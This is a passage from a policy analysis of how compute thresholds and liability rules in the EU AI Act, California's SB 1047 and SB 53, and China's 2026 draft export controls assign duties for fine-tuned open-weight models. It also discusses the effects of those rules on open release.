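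Z.AI released its later model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners examined it first, then the company widened access, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework doesn't specify whether those evaluations included modified versions of the model, so the release is better evidence of caution than of testing for modifications.

Staged release could make such tests more realistic. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which explains how the company decided to publish its Inkling models, suggests steps such as monitored access and hosted fine-tuning before full release. While customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, the developer can see what their modifications do and can still withdraw access. But attackers have good reason to wait for the weights, so this stage probably reveals more about accidental damage than about deliberate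 misuse.

The reply works best for loss of safeguards, because a provider can measure what a model does when it no longer refuses. It works less well for training in a dangerous field, where the result depends on data and methods that may not exist at release. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* still lists as open problems whether safeguards can survive hostile or ordinary further training, and what dangerous abilities a model can learn from filtered data. For very heavy training, where testing in advance is least realistic, a regulator can at least use the amount of compute as a sign that the provider's tests may no longer apply.

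The reply also depends on someone requiring the provider to test. In the one well-documented case of a developer testing modified versions, the model was gpt-oss-120b, which is below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, so the Act does not presume that it needs such testing.

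## Effects on base-model providers and open release

When a law exempts a fine-tuner, the duties for the fine-tuned model fall either on the base-model provider, who may never have heard of the fine-tuner, or on nobody. Leaving them with the provider can discourage companies from publishing weights. Cumulative counting gives the duties to the fine-tuner instead, but this makes a large open-weight model less attractive to build on.

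### Below the European trigger

The European Commission's guidelines specify when a modifier becomes a provider, but not who is responsible for a modification below the trigger. Orrick sees two possible results. The guidelines may imply that the original provider stays responsible for the modified model, even though it didn't make the change. Alternatively, a modified model with different biases and risks might circulate with outdated documentation, because the AI Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the provider anything.

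Probably no one has a duty to document a third party's fine-tuned version, though the first reading has some support. A provider's duties last for the model's whole life cycle, and Orrick notes that two official forms, one for model documentation and one for the summary of training data, have space for information about fine-tuned versions. But that space more naturally fits a provider's own updates, because a provider documents the model it places on the market, and it did not place the third party's version there.

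Risk assessment is different because the provider of a systemic-risk model has to consider before release what other people may do with the weights. The Commission defended its trigger partly by saying that a provider could not have foreseen the effects of a larger modification, which implies that providers should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If a provider later learned that a popular derivative had lost its safeguards, it would probably have to revise its assessment of the original model, but that is much less work than testing every derivative.

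Orrick advises providers to manage the uncertainty by contract. A licence could require the modifier to report changes, accept audits, supply documentation and reimburse the provider for any fine that the changes cause. This may work for a company with a few dozen commercial customers, but it is much less useful to a provider whose weights anyone can download, because anonymous users are unlikely to send reports or repay fines.

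Such terms may also disqualify the provider from the open-licence exemption. Under the guidelines, a free and open-source licence must grant the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model, although it may include reasonable safety restrictions. A provider that loses the exemption for a model below 10^25 FLOP takes on more documentation duties. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so the Act gives providers of the largest models the least reason to keep their licences open.

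### The dispute over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 explicitly made the developer of a covered model responsible for many derivatives. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in June 2024 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. It also required a safety protocol before training, which had to give "reasonable assurance" against such risks, and reasonable safeguards before release. Both the protocol and the safeguards had to cover derivatives.

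Open-source developers feared that the bill would require a "kill switch" in every model they downloaded. They also disputed whether anyone who publishes weights could be responsible for what others do with them. The formal opponents on the committee's list were business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet.

The committee had a good reply to the first concern. The bill required a developer to be able to shut down the covered model and any derivatives "controlled by" the developer. It counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the shutdown duty did not cover copies on other people's computers.

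The reply did not address the second concern. The words "controlled by" limited the shutdown duty, but the committee's summary of the release conditions contains no such limit. To comply, an open-weight developer would have had to assess in advance the risk from versions made by others. It would also have had to devise safeguards that reasonably prevented critical harm even after further training, though determined fine-tuning usually removes existing safeguards.

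Developers also had to certify their compliance every year for as long as a covered model remained available to the public. A company that sells access to a model can withdraw it, but published weights stay available indefinitely, so this duty might never have ended for developers who released their weights.

The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to 10 per cent of the base model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Training a base model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would take about $140 million of chip time at Heim and Koessler's prices, so the penalties could reach about $14 million and $42 million. In the draft the committee analysed, the state could seek them only if there had been harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Still, a developer that failed to guard against a $700 modification could have faced a first penalty of 20,000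 times that amount.

Supporters also argued that the duties were modest. The committee pointed to the $100 million cost threshold and to developers' claims that they already did similar tests. The bill reserved a seat on its oversight board for the open-source community and created an advisory committee on open-source AI. These points show that few companies would have had duties, but they are weaker evidence about the effect on open release, because one company's decision to withhold a frontier-scale model affects everyone who would have built on it.

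The dispute continued after the bill was amended. In June, the committee replaced the relative threshold for passing responsibility to a fine-tuner with a fixed one and removed the "limited duty exemption", which had let a developer avoid most duties by ruling out dangerous capabilities in advance. The version that passed in August required "reasonable care" instead of reasonable assurance, a more familiar legal standard and probably an easier one for an open-weight developer to meet, but the developer's duties still covered derivatives. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, criticising it for regulating models by size and cost, which left open who should be responsible for derivatives. Because the bill never took effect, the claim that it would have stopped open releases was never tested.

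### "Substantially modified" versions under SB 53

SB 53 dropped the requirement that a developer prevent harm from derivatives, but it requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, said the bill appeared to hold the original developer responsible even when an unaffiliated person made the modification. The developer might not know about the change, and could hardly get details of it from someone anonymous. The post proposed a sentence to rule this out, but the enacted law does not contain it.

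The enacted law probably doesn't need it. A frontier developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" the model, and deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The natural reading is that the developer must report on what it deploys itself. Otherwise it would have to publish a report by the time a stranger uploads a file, without knowing the upload was coming.

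Two other provisions strengthen the concern. The first requires large frontier developers to describe how they determine when their models "are substantially modified" enough to need a new report, without specifying who does the modifying. However, each developer sets its own criteria, so it can limit them to its own changes. The second requires a developer to report critical safety incidents involving its own frontier models. If a modified copy injured someone, it is unclear whether the copy would still count as the original developer's model, so a developer that learned of such an incident would be safer reporting it.

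A provider that hosts fine-tuned versions for its customers makes the modified model available itself, so it may well have to publish a new report if the change is substantial. SB 53 may therefore create more work for providers that host fine-tuned models than for those that release open weights.

When a stranger fine-tunes an open-weight model, the only party left who might have to report is the fine-tuner. *More on SB 53* reads the law as counting only the fine-tuner's own compute, so no one has to report. A reader argues in a comment below the post that the law counts the whole model's compute, in which case the fine-tuner would have to report. The post predicts that large companies will avoid the law's duties by customising other companies' frontier models instead of training their own, and that California will eventually pass a law to cover them.

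### Incentives under each counting rule

A provider that wants others to build on its model has a reason to care about those developers' legal position, especially when the model is near the threshold. Suppose a provider is choosing between a training run of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and one of 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how much new compute a fine-tuner could add before taking on systemic-risk duties at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with costs at Heim and Koessler's prices.

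| Rule | Base model of 9.7 × 10^24 | Base model of 1.03 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 3 × 10^23 ($210,000) | None |
| Incremental | 10^25 ($7 million) | 10^25 ($7 million) |
| One-third trigger | 3.2 × 10^24 ($2.3 million) | 3.4 × 10^24 ($2.4 million) |

Under cumulative counting, training the base model 6 per cent longer would give every fine-tuner the duties of a systemic-risk provider, so the base-model provider has a strong reason to stop just below the threshold. The other two rules don't create that reason, and the one-third trigger gives it a slight reason to train a larger base model. Under all three rules, the provider also has a reason to stay below 10^25 because above that it must assess systemic risk itself. An outside estimate puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro 3 per cent below the threshold, but the margin of error is larger than 3 per cent, and nothing suggests that DeepSeek chose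 the size for legal reasons.

The rules also differ in whether secrecy about compute helps or hurts the people who build on a model. Under the Commission's April 2025 draft, a provider just below the threshold could have protected its users by keeping its compute figure secret, because the cumulative test didn't apply to modifiers who couldn't be expected to know it. Under the final guidelines, secrecy hurts modifiers instead, because those who can't estimate the figure face a lower trigger. Incremental counting makes the figure irrelevant to fine-tuners. Many providers withhold their compute or token counts, but probably more because of commercial secrecy and copyright disputes over training data than because of the wording of a rule that affects few of their users.

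A provider can also restrict its licence by region. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4 withholds rights to the multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the EU. The restriction does not cover people who only use products built on the models. Meta did the same with Llama 3.2 in 2024. It had blamed unpredictable European regulation, and reports at the time linked the decision to privacy law and the use of Europeans' data for training. The upper-tier compute threshold is unlikely to be the cause. The released Llama 4 models have 17 billion active parameters, so training on even 40 trillion tokens would take only about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

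Excluding the EU can also shift duties to European companies. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a provider clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider. This applies even if the company did no training, so none of the three counting rules would exempt it.

The most drastic response for a provider is to stop publishing weights. Cumulative counting could encourage this indirectly, since a company that publishes weights to win users gains less if using them brings legal duties. Incremental and relative rules could encourage it directly if courts or regulators adopted Orrick's first reading and held the provider responsible for every exempt derivative. No developer appears to have publicly cited a European or Californian counting rule as a reason for withholding weights, but this is only weak evidence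 that the rules have no effect, because companies rarely explain why they didn't release something.

### China's draft export rules

In October 2026, China proposed to use the 10^26 FLOP threshold for export control. Its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would require a licence to export the core technology of leading AI models, including their weights and source code. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced Technologies* (2026), a model would be covered if it met any one of these tests:

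- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The compute test would currently cover no released Chinese models. The largest are estimated at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter that studied the draft closely. The parameter test would cover four models: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8. The tests give such different results because large Chinese models usually have a mixture-of-experts design. One of the Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters but only 95 billion active ones, so it would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

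According to the ministry's published answers, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the rules depend on whether restricted technology leaves China. The answers don't mention fine-tuned models. If Airbnb fine-tunes a copy of Qwen that it has already downloaded in the United States, it exports nothing from China, but a Chinese company that fine-tuned a model at home and supplied the new weights to a foreign customer would be exporting technology.

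For that company, the parameter test works much like cumulative counting. Full fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so every fine-tuned version of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 has at least 2 trillion parameters, however little compute the fine-tuning used. The draft's exemption for technology already in the public domain covers Kimi K3's published weights, but probably not unpublished weights derived from them. The compute test has a gap similar to SB 53's, since Akin's summary doesn't specify whether compute used by another company counts.

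The top-ten test could cover a derivative even if its base model is exempt. ChinaTalk lists specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety performance and training efficiency among the test's measures, so a company that fine-tuned a mid-sized model into one of the ten best at a specialised task, or one of the ten safest, might need a licence. The draft does not specify who would rank the models.

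The draft would also restrict models that are trained on China's "important data" and offered as a service. Regulators define this data broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, describes an exception for models that meet several safety conditions and have no more than 0.1 per cent important data in their training data.

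That exception raises the same counting problem for data. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 100 million tokens of important data, and the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens of other text. The important data is less than 0.001 per cent of all the training data, far below the limit, but 100 per cent of the fine-tuning data. If the base model's tokens count, a fine-tuner could use up to about 15 billion tokens of important data and stay within the limit, although the other conditions would still apply. The law firm's analysis doesn't discuss which total to use. It notes that the ministry has not fully defined the exclusion for lightweight versions on phones and other devices, so a compressed or distilled model may or may not qualify.

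As written, the draft favours open release. Publishing a model openly would qualify for an automatic licence, and once the weights are public they fall outside the controls. A company that supplied the same weights privately to a foreign cloud provider would apparently need an ordinary licence. ChinaTalk expected companies to publish large models before the rules become final, or to design models with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters. But Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cited in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), expected the requirements to delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies and thought it unclear what automatic licensing would mean in practice.

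Exporters have had to register the listed technologies since 16 October, before any final decision on the draft. A week later, 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a report from a state-media account, claimed that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. Companies also kept releasing smaller open models. Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing power* (2026) reported that iFlytek published a 293-billion-parameter model on 22 October, and *Китай обучил ИИ-модель на 285 млрд параметров с помощью 8192 собственных ускорителей* (2026) reported an open 285-billion-parameter model from China Telecom in late November. Both models are far below 2 trillion parameters, so they provide little evidence of how the rules affect the largest models.

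Alibaba's behaviour is more informative but harder to interpret. In July, it said it would publish the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 (Xinhua, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026). Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that by mid-November the company had released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. The article links the decision to official concern about AI-assisted hacking but quotes no explanation from Alibaba. The draft alone wouldn't have required Alibaba to withhold the weights, since open release would qualify for an automatic licence. The company may have worried about misuse, expected stricter final rules or wanted to earn more from selling access.

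Other companies kept to their release plans but changed their models. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before release, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, so reducing these abilities directly lowers the risk of breaking the rules. It also gives fine-tuners a starting model that is worse at hacking, which no compute threshold does, although someone with suitable data might be able to train the abilities back in.

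The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) defended the draft without announcing a final version. Law-firm notes posted in early December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), still described it as a proposal, though the firms may have written them earlier. The parameter test could soon matter much more, because Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Those models and any fully fine-tuned versions of them would exceed the 2-trillion limit.
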